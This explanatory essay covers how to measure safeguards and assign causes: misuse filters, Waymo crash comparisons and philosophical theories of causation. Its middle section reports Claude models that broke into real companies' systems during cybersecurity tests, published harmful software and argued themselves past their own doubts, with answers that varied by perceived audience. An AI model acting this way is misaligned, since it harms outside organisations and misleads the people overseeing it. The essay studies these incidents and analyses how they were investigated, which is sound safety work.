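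Comparable studies of safeguards on deployed AI models seem harder to find, though companies may run some privately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can also estimate a safeguard's effect with a mathematical model. Testers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer uses the model to estimate from this how much misuse the safeguards deter. The result is a forecast, and a developer would still need something like a comparison group to check it.

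### When the comparison breaks down

All of these methods except the randomised rollout require the outside event to affect both groups in a similar way, and it may not. Suppose malware accounts for 80 of the filtered product's 120 cases but only 20 of the sister product's 100, and fraudulent emails account for the rest. The rival's model is good at code, so it draws away half of the malware writers but only a quarter of the fraudsters. The sister product loses 10 malware cases and 20 fraud cases, for the observed fall of 30. Without the filter, the filtered product would have lost 40 malware cases and 10 fraud cases, and fallen to 70. The filter therefore prevented 10 cases, rather than 24 or 30. Counting the two kinds of misuse separately would have revealed this.

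The event can also change how well the safeguard works, as the forum's guide did. Suppose that without the filter, the product would usually have 120 cases a month, 80 from casual misusers and 40 from skilled ones, and that the filter stops half of the casual cases but only 5% of the skilled ones. In an ordinary month, it would stop 42 of the 120 cases, or 35%. If the rival takes away 36 casual cases, 84 remain and the filter stops 24 of them, or 29%. The estimate of 24 is correct only for the month of the launch, and a better comparison group wouldn't make it apply to ordinary months.

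Misuse can also move from one group to the other. Suppose 10 of the sister product's 70 cases came from people whom the filter had turned away. Without the filter, the sister product's cases would have fallen to 60, a drop of 40%. Subtraction then gives 20 cases kept off the filtered product instead of 30, and the percentage method gives 12 instead of 24. Ten of those cases still happened on the sister product, so the filter prevented only 10 cases by subtraction, or 2 by the percentage method. The developer can account for this movement by counting misuse across all of its products. But it can't count misuse on a rival's product, and its own logs can't distinguish a misuser who moved to the rival from one who gave up.

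Randomly assigning accounts doesn't stop people from switching between groups, because one person can open an account in each. Assigning whole organisations or countries makes switching harder, but it leaves fewer units to compare.

A safeguard's benefits can also spread to the comparison group, which makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. Campbell and Ross suggest that drivers in neighbouring states may have slowed down because of Connecticut's crackdown. More distant states would not have been affected, but their weather and driving habits would have been less like Connecticut's. The filter's developer faces the same trade-off, because the product most like its own is also the one that blocked misusers are most likely to try next.

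### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

In the randomised trial of the filter, withholding it from half of the accounts led to 16 additional incidents. The developer could have asked its customers to agree to the trial, but not the people who received the fraudulent emails, who bore most of the harm.

But the developer didn't know beforehand that the filter would prevent 16 incidents. If it had given every account an untested filter that did nothing, it might have relied on that filter for years and never built a better one. A trial is also easier to defend when some accounts would have to wait anyway. If engineers can only connect a quarter of the accounts each week, choosing the order at random leaves no more people unprotected than any other order would.

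For the most serious harms, the case for withholding a safeguard is very weak. A developer shouldn't switch off a filter against biological weapons for half of its users, and such attacks are so rare that the developer would probably learn nothing from the trial. If the filter instead runs silently on the comparison group, recording requests without blocking them, staff who read the records would know about particular crimes in progress and be letting them continue. Comparing two versions of the filter is often a better option. It can show which version to keep without leaving any users unprotected, although it can't show how much misuse either version prevents in total.

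Some resistance to comparison groups comes more from fear of a bad evaluation than from ethical concerns. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than individual administrators, because he expected threatened administrators to sabotage the measurements. The same risk arises if a company judges its safety team by whether the filter succeeds and also lets that team count the incidents.

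### Waymo and the average driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has far more data than the filter's developer. It reports on its safety impact page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so the result depends heavily on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate.

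Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% involving human drivers that are never reported to police. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) also matched vehicle types, road types and locations.

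Removing that last correction, by multiplying the human rate by 0.68, would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%, so the finding doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and that figure isn't corrected for underreporting.

The measured effect depends heavily on location. Waymo's own injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This explains most of the variation in Waymo's reported reductions, which range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, dividing crashes by miles isn't enough for a valid comparison if the benchmark doesn't fit the place and the driving conditions.

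In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes from the same years, so a change in general traffic conditions should have affected both groups. They read descriptions of the robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, instead of correcting for crashes that people don't report. They found that the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries.

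That is close to Waymo's 82%, but the human injury rates behind the two figures differ greatly in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the rate there at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. Waymo's correction for underreporting explains a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of about 3.6 covers everything else, including Teoh and colleagues' use of the whole urban area, with Oakland and other places where Waymo didn't operate. Comparing the 0.67 rate for Waymo's own cars with their 1.27 would still give a 47% reduction. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because it counts even minor injuries for Waymo's cars in dense districts, but only police-reported injuries for human drivers across a wider region.

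Teoh and colleagues' figures also allow a rough version of the check on an unaffected outcome. A car has much less control over being rear-ended than over hitting the car in front. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The 40% may reflect smoother braking, or chance, since the 95% interval just includes no difference. Even if all of it came from an unfair benchmark, and the same bias affected every type of crash, Waymo's overall crash rate would still be only about half the human rate. The evidence that its cars crash less per mile on city streets is therefore strong, although the exact percentage is debatable.

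Critics also question whether the average driver is the right comparison. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes the worst drivers, and cites the researcher Phil Koopman, who prefers a "careful and competent" human driver as the standard. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, where some people drive drunk. That answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison.

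Empty cars also affect the injury figure. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the Waymos in crashes serious enough to report had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. The airbag figure also helps check for this, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. A rate per mile also leaves out any extra driving that robotaxis cause. At Waymo's reported rates, though, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

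The independence of the evidence has been contentious. In January 2026, Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* argued that nobody yet knows. Henry Liu, an expert he consulted, found Waymo's numbers promising but had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. The study by Teoh and colleagues partly meets Liu's objection, although they still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage figures.

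Other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage. This can show, for example, that collisions at junctions make up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but a company with that mix could still crash more often than human drivers.

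Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles come from versions that no longer run. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each. Both points are right, so the crash comparison is better evidence about Waymo's record so far than about its next software update.

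The 82% also covers only surface streets. Sataua reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Even if the comparison had included freeways, these incidents wouldn't have changed its injury figures, because it counts only crashes.

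## Can a single incident be replayed to find its cause?

Investigators can replay an incident by rerunning a recording or reconstruction of it with one element changed. This lets them investigate why a particular crash happened, or whether another driver would have avoided it, which a crash rate can't show. For a road crash, engineers use video and vehicle data to work out where everyone was and how fast they were moving. They then replace the real driver with a simulated one, present the same hazard at the same moment, and compare the two outcomes.

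### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. She had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

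Waymo describes the model behind the 14 mph estimate only as "peer-reviewed". It is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a simulated driver that Waymo's researchers introduced in 2022. NIEON is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but it takes as long as an alert human to notice a hazard and brake. That makes it a tougher comparison than the average driver in Waymo's crash statistics.

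The gap between the two impact speeds comes from a very small difference in timing. If a car starts braking at speed u and slows at a steady rate a over a distance d, its speed v at the end is given by

v² = u² − 2ad.

If both drivers brake hard on a dry road, slowing by 26 feet per second every second, it takes about 10.5 feet to slow from 17 to 6 mph and about 3.8 feet to slow from 17 to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the difference in roughly a quarter of a second. A human who braked that much sooner than the simulated one would have done as well as the Waymo, so the claim depends on the model's human reaction times being accurate to within a fraction of a second.

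A bigger objection is that a careful driver might have slowed down earlier. Waymo's comparison leaves this out, because its simulated driver takes over when the child comes into view and the car is already doing 17 mph. On the same assumptions, a car that approached at 15 mph and began braking where the Waymo did would have stopped about a foot short of her. From 13 mph, even the simulated driver would have stopped more than two feet short of her if it needed a full second to react. These are rough figures, and a slower car would also have arrived later, when she might already have crossed. But they suggest that the driver's speed before the child appeared mattered at least as much as their reactions afterwards.

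Federal investigators are looking at the earlier part of the drive. Five days after the collision, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, began investigating whether the car had used "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, released preliminary findings in March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed and no comparison with a human. The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road in front of it. In September the board was still working out the probable cause.

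The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a stretch with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concludes that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That could be right, but the car had just turned from a stop sign, so it may have been accelerating gently and passed 15 mph only after the limit changed. Even within the limit, a driver can be going too fast past a line of cars with children getting out.

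### Anthropic changes its explanation

AI developers can go further than crash investigators because they can put the actual model, rather than a simulated stand-in, back into the recorded situation. Anthropic did this after some of its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems.

Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on another machine in a made-up network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the tests. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do. The tests were therefore safe only if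 Irregular's environment was sealed.

Each of the three incidents involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with almost the same name, and attacked it in all four runs of the test. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target when the test environment shut the target down. It searched elsewhere and broke into a real company's system, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

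In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It argued that the models had read that there was no internet and so had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. It was also cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had decided to stop. Fortune (2026) repeated both points the next day. However, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone too far whatever the model believed, and it warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison of models.

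A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) no longer treated the incidents as only operational failures. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, saying it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

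Anthropic started with a benign explanation and found that it didn't hold up, which is unusual for such an investigation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action doesn't prove a model is misaligned, because the model may have acted for benign reasons, and that researchers who have studied worrying behaviour closely have mostly found benign explanations.

### How resampling works

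Much of the new evidence came from a kind of replay called resampling. Researchers take a transcript, which records everything the model read, wrote and did, in order, and cut it off just before a decision. They edit one part of what remains, for example by adding a notice or changing a company's name. Then they run the model from the cutoff many times and count how often it takes the action they are studying.

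They also need to run the unedited transcript many times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may decide differently the second time even if nothing has changed. The effect of an edit is

(share of unedited runs with the action) − (share of edited runs with the action).

This works much like the randomised rollout of a filter, except that the researchers compare copies of one moment instead of groups of accounts. The copies share the same history, so only the edit and chance can make them differ. The researchers also don't have to trust the model's explanation of why it acted.

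### Why did Opus 4.7 attack a real company?

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the website was real and had real users. When Anthropic interrupted copies of the run to ask, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. If it carried on because it thought it had permission, evidence that it lacked permission should change its behavior a lot, and further evidence that the company was real should change it little.

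| Version of the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further | Any action against the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Added record of a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Added notice that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Added message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results fit that prediction. The notice cut the overall rate from 69% to 23% and nearly eliminated the more serious actions, such as trying to change data.

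The published percentages would fit 48 runs of each version, with some action taken in 33, 32, 11 and 0 of them. If that is right and the runs were independent, the fall from 33 to 11 is far too large to be chance. The fall from 33 to 32 is consistent with no effect, but also with a drop of up to about 17 or 20 percentage points, so the business record may still have had a moderate effect. A true rate as high as 6% could produce no actions in 48 runs, so the operator's message may not be completely reliable.

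These figures also help estimate whether a notice would have prevented the original incident. Of every 33 runs that act without the notice, at most 11 would also act with it, so at least 22 would not. If the unedited replays fairly represent the original decision, the chance that a notice would have prevented the attack is at least two thirds.

The experiment can't show that evidence about permission always affects this model more than evidence that the company is real. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so the business record added little new information, while the notice contradicted the model's assumption that it had permission. The model had rarely examined that assumption, and its reasoning raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged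 every time that it did not.

The result is also useful for writing test prompts. The original prompts described the limits of the environment ("no internet access") but did not instruct the models to stay within them. Anthropic now asks testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, so that a model still has a rule to follow if it finds that a description of its environment is false.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of reality

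Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic tested whether the model really believed this by replaying the incident from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. In the unedited version, the model wrote in about 11% of replays that the target might be real. When researchers added signs that the target was real, this rose to 88%, but the share of replays in which the model acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

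An honest mistake about the simulation doesn't explain that result well, because correcting most of the mistake should then have reduced the model's actions. But when researchers added a line stating outright that the model was dealing with a live host on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This pattern is closer to recklessness, because the model went ahead despite a serious possibility of harm and stopped only when harm was certain.

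There is also evidence that Mythos 5's reading of the situation was biased. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the result of each action in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence that way after only 1% of its actions. Its answers also depended on the apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when researchers described the question as a private note.

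Momentum may be part of the explanation. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A warning at the start of a run that lasts many hours may therefore be much less effective than a short test would suggest.

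### The research model's good decision

The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging part of the July account. Anthropic replayed the incident from the moment the model recognised a real company's name, running up to ten actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

The model's decision to back off did depend on evidence, because it never recurred when researchers swapped in the name of a fictional company. When they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. A neutral opening sentence also raised the rate of backing off, from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect of an insertion can evidently come from interrupting the model, whatever the words mean. The 100% rate with the statement about reality should therefore be compared with 14% rather than 5.5%, which still leaves a difference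 of 86 percentage points.

A low rate over ten actions doesn't necessarily mean that the model would have gone on indefinitely. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

But if the same thing kept it going in each stretch, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but either way, the company whose system it had entered was relying on luck for when it stopped.

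The July account also suggested that newer models might respond better. Replays from the same moment only weakly support this. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are both newer than the models in the incidents. Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of the replays, but Opus 5 never did.

### Two but-for causes

A but-for cause is something without which the result would not have occurred. The open connection was clearly one, and no replay is needed to show it, because a model in a sealed environment can't reach an outside company. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

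To test whether the models' conduct was also a cause, an investigator has to leave the connection open and change the model. Anthropic did this by giving the transcripts to its other models at the moments of decision. At the point where Opus 4.7 discovered the real company, it held back on the next turn in about 17% of replays, while Mythos 5.1 did so in about 82%. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it held back in about 23% of replays, while Opus 5 did so in all of them. With the same open connection and misleading prompt, a different model would often have acted differently. The harm needed both the connection and the conduct, unlike harder cases in which either cause alone would have been enough.

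The July explanation's mistake was to treat blame for the connection as reducing blame for the model. A person who finds a bank's door unlocked and empties the safe can't blame the theft entirely on the lock. The models should be judged on how they behaved once they had access, given what they could see. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet, and then argued itself out of the idea. Opus 4.7 knew it was handling real people's data and didn't ask who had allowed it to. Both fell short of what a developer should expect of a model it is about to release.

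However, the test's designers had made good conduct harder. The prompts contained a false statement, Opus 4.7's fictional target shared a name with a real company, and the research model had no way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In a fourth incident, which came to light in August, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outside system. A working command might have prevented that harm even with the connection open.

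This kind of conduct can occur without an accidental connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. If Irregular had configured its network correctly, the July incidents would not have occurred, but Mythos 5 would still have had the weakness that AISI found. Anthropic also checked whether safeguards missing from its own tests would have stopped the runs. It found that most would have, although some would have missed at least one incident.

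A replay can also start partway through training, to look for causes of the model's conduct. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It chose the version without them, partly because staff found it much more usable. After the incidents, its researchers trained a new branch from a mid-training checkpoint, using a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new branch averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. This doesn't exactly replay the original choice, because the new set of exercises was wider than the one Anthropic had dropped. But Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that the choice was a mistake, which makes the model's conduct partly the result of its developer's decision.

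### How far to trust a replay

Anthropic lists several weaknesses in resampling. The edited transcripts can't perfectly reproduce the original test environment. In replays of more than one turn, another Claude model also has to make up the results of each action, because the model can't be allowed to attack the real company again. A small inconsistency in a made-up result might lead the model to suspect it is in a simulation, which is the suspicion these experiments study.

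A replay also keeps everything that happened before the cut. If a model has already spent hours on an attack, some of what it does next may only be a continuation of that. The experiment with the reminder shows that this effect can be large. Waymo's simulated driver has the same problem, because it takes over a car already moving at 17 mph. In both cases, investigators learn how a different driver or model would have handled the final moments, but not whether a better one would have got into that position at all. This objection applies especially to the swaps between models, since Opus 5 was continuing a history it might never have produced itself.

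Starting from scratch avoids the inherited history, but the model may recognise that the situation is simulated. Anthropic had each model attempt a simulated version of the capture-the-flag scenario from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly this time, that the situation was fake in some way. The program running the scenario was also designed to draw out bad behaviour. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the percentages, though even the ranking may depend on how the program works.

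Automated graders are another possible source of error, because they classified most of the results and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them all by hand. The company has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single rate, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort both versions in the same way. That supports the conclusion that the notice restrained Opus 4.7. It offers less support for the exact 5.5% figure for the research model, although the grader would have to be very wrong to make a dependable decision look that rare.

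Anthropic says it still trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than it trusts resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of July, when taking the written reasoning at face value led it to the wrong explanation. Limited experience is some reason to be cautious about resampling in general, but the Mythos 5 replays showed a gap between what the model said and what it did that nobody could have measured from its words alone.

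Outsiders have not yet been able to settle such disagreements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the investigations in depth, as The Decoder reported. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from that work by early December. Its October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. For now, the replay results come only from Anthropic, whose models and decisions they concern. The September account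 was much less flattering to Anthropic than the July one, which is some reason to believe it, but another team might replay different moments and make different edits.

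## How should credit be divided when more than one cause was enough?

In Anthropic's July incidents, the open connection and the models' reckless conduct were both but-for causes, because the break-ins would not have happened if either had been absent. The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Removing one would not have changed the result, so the test implies that neither caused it.

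### Two failures of the but-for test

Suppose a customer asks the developer's model to write malware. A second provider hosts the model and runs its own block. The developer's filter and the provider's block check the request at the same moment, and both refuse it. Either one alone would have stopped the request, so neither is a but-for cause, meaning one without which the request would have gone through. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide, gives the example of two people who shoot a third at the same time. We might call both shots causes or partial causes of the death, but we would hardly conclude that neither was a cause.

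On another day, an outage at the data centre stops a similar request before it reaches the filter, which would have blocked it. Again, neither the outage nor the filter passes the test, because if either had been absent, the other would still have stopped the request. But this time the outage alone stopped the request and the filter never ran, which makes this a case of preemption.

Developers who layer their defences should expect to see both cases often. If each of three layers would have stopped a request on its own, the but-for test implies that none of them made a difference, and a developer who took this literally could remove all three.

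### Better definitions of a cause

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis tried to repair the test by counting one event as a cause of another if a series of steps connects them and each step would not have happened without the one before (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

This works for some kinds of preemption. Suppose the outage switches off the filter a second before the server drops the request. The outage isn't a but-for cause, since without it the filter would have stopped the request. But the server dropped the request because of the outage, and with the filter already off, only the drop could stop the request. Each step in the chain depends on the one before it, so the outage is a cause.

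In the original example, the chain is broken because the filter is still running downstream of the outage. If any step between the outage and the end of the request were removed, the request would go on to the filter, which would block it. Under Lewis's 1973 theory, therefore, nothing counts as a cause.

In 2000 Lewis proposed a broader test, "influence", which also covers when and how an event happens. A slightly different outage would have stopped the request at a slightly different moment, while slightly different filter rules would have changed nothing, so the outage counts as the cause. But the test counts too many things as causes. Critics point out that if December rain delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain counts as a cause of the fire. Similarly, a slow network that delays a refusal by half a second would count as a cause of the refusal.

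Lewis didn't use overdetermination to test his theory, because he thought people have no clear judgements about it. That was reasonable for a philosopher, but it doesn't much help a developer decide whether to keep both blocks.

Lawyers have the NESS test, which Hart and Honoré first described and Richard Wright worked out in detail. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were enough for the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. The filter's refusal passes, because one refusal is enough to stop a request. The provider's refusal passes for the same reason. (Tort law has separate rules on intervening causes, which can excuse someone who passes.)

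Preemption is harder for NESS. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that Pamela also has to be alive when the poison takes effect, and she wasn't. Halpern objects that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because Pamela ends up dead whether the poison kills her or she has already died.

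The same problem arises with the filter. If the filter is on and would recognise the request, no malware comes out, whether or not the request reaches it. Wright could get the right answer by adding the condition that the request reaches the filter, but NESS doesn't define "sufficient" in a way that explains why the condition is needed.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, make such judgements precise by writing equations for how each event depends on others. For the two blocks, let F be 1 if the filter refuses the request and 0 if it doesn't, let P be the same for the provider's block, and let S be 1 if the request fails. Then

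S = max(F, P).

The outage example needs more variables, to record which of the two actually stopped the request. Let O be 1 if there is an outage, N be 1 if the filter is switched on, K be 1 if the outage kills the request, and B be 1 if the filter blocks it. Then

K = O

B = N × (1 − K)

S = max(K, B).

That day O and N were both 1, so K was 1, B was 0 and S was 1. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an evaluator sets a variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it.

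Halpern and Pearl's original definition lets the evaluator change other variables, within limits, before applying the but-for test. If the provider had not refused, the result would have depended on the filter, so the filter's refusal is a cause. The provider's refusal is a cause by the same argument. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the evaluator hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. A cause is then a smallest set of events that would have changed the result if they had been different and some of the other variables had been held fixed. The filter's refusal alone doesn't qualify, because the provider also refused. The two refusals together are the cause, and each is part of it.

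Both versions identify the outage as the cause in the other example. The filter never blocked the request, so the evaluator can hold B at 0. Setting O to 0 then makes K and S 0 as well, so the outage is a cause. The filter is not a cause, because K is still 1 when it is switched off, and nothing changes whichever variables the evaluator holds at their actual values.

These equations can also repair Wright's NESS test. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, uses them to define a version of the test and shows that it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

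The 2015 change matters on days when nobody attacks. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the original definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because it would have saved the victim if the coffee had been poisoned. A filter would likewise be a cause of safety on a day when every misuser had left for a rival. Under the 2015 definition, the filter isn't a cause by itself, but the filter and the lack of attacks together are. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable but accepts that intuitions may differ.

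### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a scale. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If it is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event becomes decisive. In an election that ends 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1.

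With the two blocks, the filter becomes decisive once the evaluator removes the provider's refusal. That is one change, so k is 1, and the filter and the provider's block each get a responsibility of 1/2. If three layers had each been enough to stop the request, each would get 1/3. Chockler and Halpern point out that low figures can be a good sign, because they mean the system can survive failures. With three such layers, the request would still be blocked if any two failed.

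The outage's responsibility is 1, because it is decisive when B keeps its actual value of 0, with no other changes needed. But this means imagining that a working filter receives the request and lets it through. Chockler and Halpern let an evaluator rule out such unreasonable scenarios. The evaluator would then have to switch the filter off to make the outage decisive, and that extra change would lower the outage's responsibility to 1/2. The filter's responsibility is 0 in both cases.

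Halpern admits the formula is naive and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative. If ten layers each stop a request, the alternative gives each layer 1/512 instead of 1/10. The two formulas always rank causes in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

These degrees need not add up to a fixed total. The open connection and the model's conduct in the July incidents would each get 1, for a total of 2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead uses the Shapley value, which divides a fixed total among the parties. Each party's share is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

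Suppose the filter refuses a request while, separately, a monitor alerts an engineer who cuts off the account. The filter is enough alone, but the monitor and the engineer are enough only together. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of the three 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one other change. Shapley values come from adding the three to a group one at a time, in all six possible orders, and crediting whichever one first makes the group able to stop the request. The filter gets the credit in four orders, and the monitor and the engineer in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

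The Shapley value is better for splitting a bonus, since it gives more credit to the filter, which did alone what the other two could only do together. But an evaluator should work out which causes actually contributed before using it. If the evaluator knows only that the outage and the filter would each have been enough, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, even if the filter never ran.

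### Credit for a filter that never ran

It seems unfair to give the developer no credit because of an outage it couldn't have predicted. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by separating responsibility from blame. They define degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations a person thought possible before acting. The same formula can measure credit when the result is good.

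Suppose the developer expected outages to kill 1% of requests when it installed the filter. For a malware request that the filter can recognise, its responsibility is 1 if there is no outage and 0 if there is one. The developer's credit is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

The filter contributed nothing to stopping this request, but installing it was almost as good a decision as it would have been if outages never happened. If the developer had installed it on servers that it knew would be down for repairs all day, the developer's credit for that day would be 0. An engineer who caused the outage by tripping over a cable also deserves almost no credit. If the engineer thought there was a one in a thousand chance that tripping would interrupt a malware request, the engineer's credit is at most 0.001, even though the outage's degree of responsibility is 1.

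For the two blocks, suppose the developer expected the provider to catch 90% of the requests that the filter catches. The filter's responsibility is 1/2 when both catch a request and 1 when the provider misses it, so the developer's credit is

0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

A developer who didn't know about the provider's block would have calculated 1. But if the provider's manual described the block, 0.55 is fairer, because the developer could easily have found out. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea the drug was dangerous for such patients, the degree of blame is 0. But if the danger is well documented in the medical literature, a court may consider what the doctor should have known, and the degree of blame is then high.

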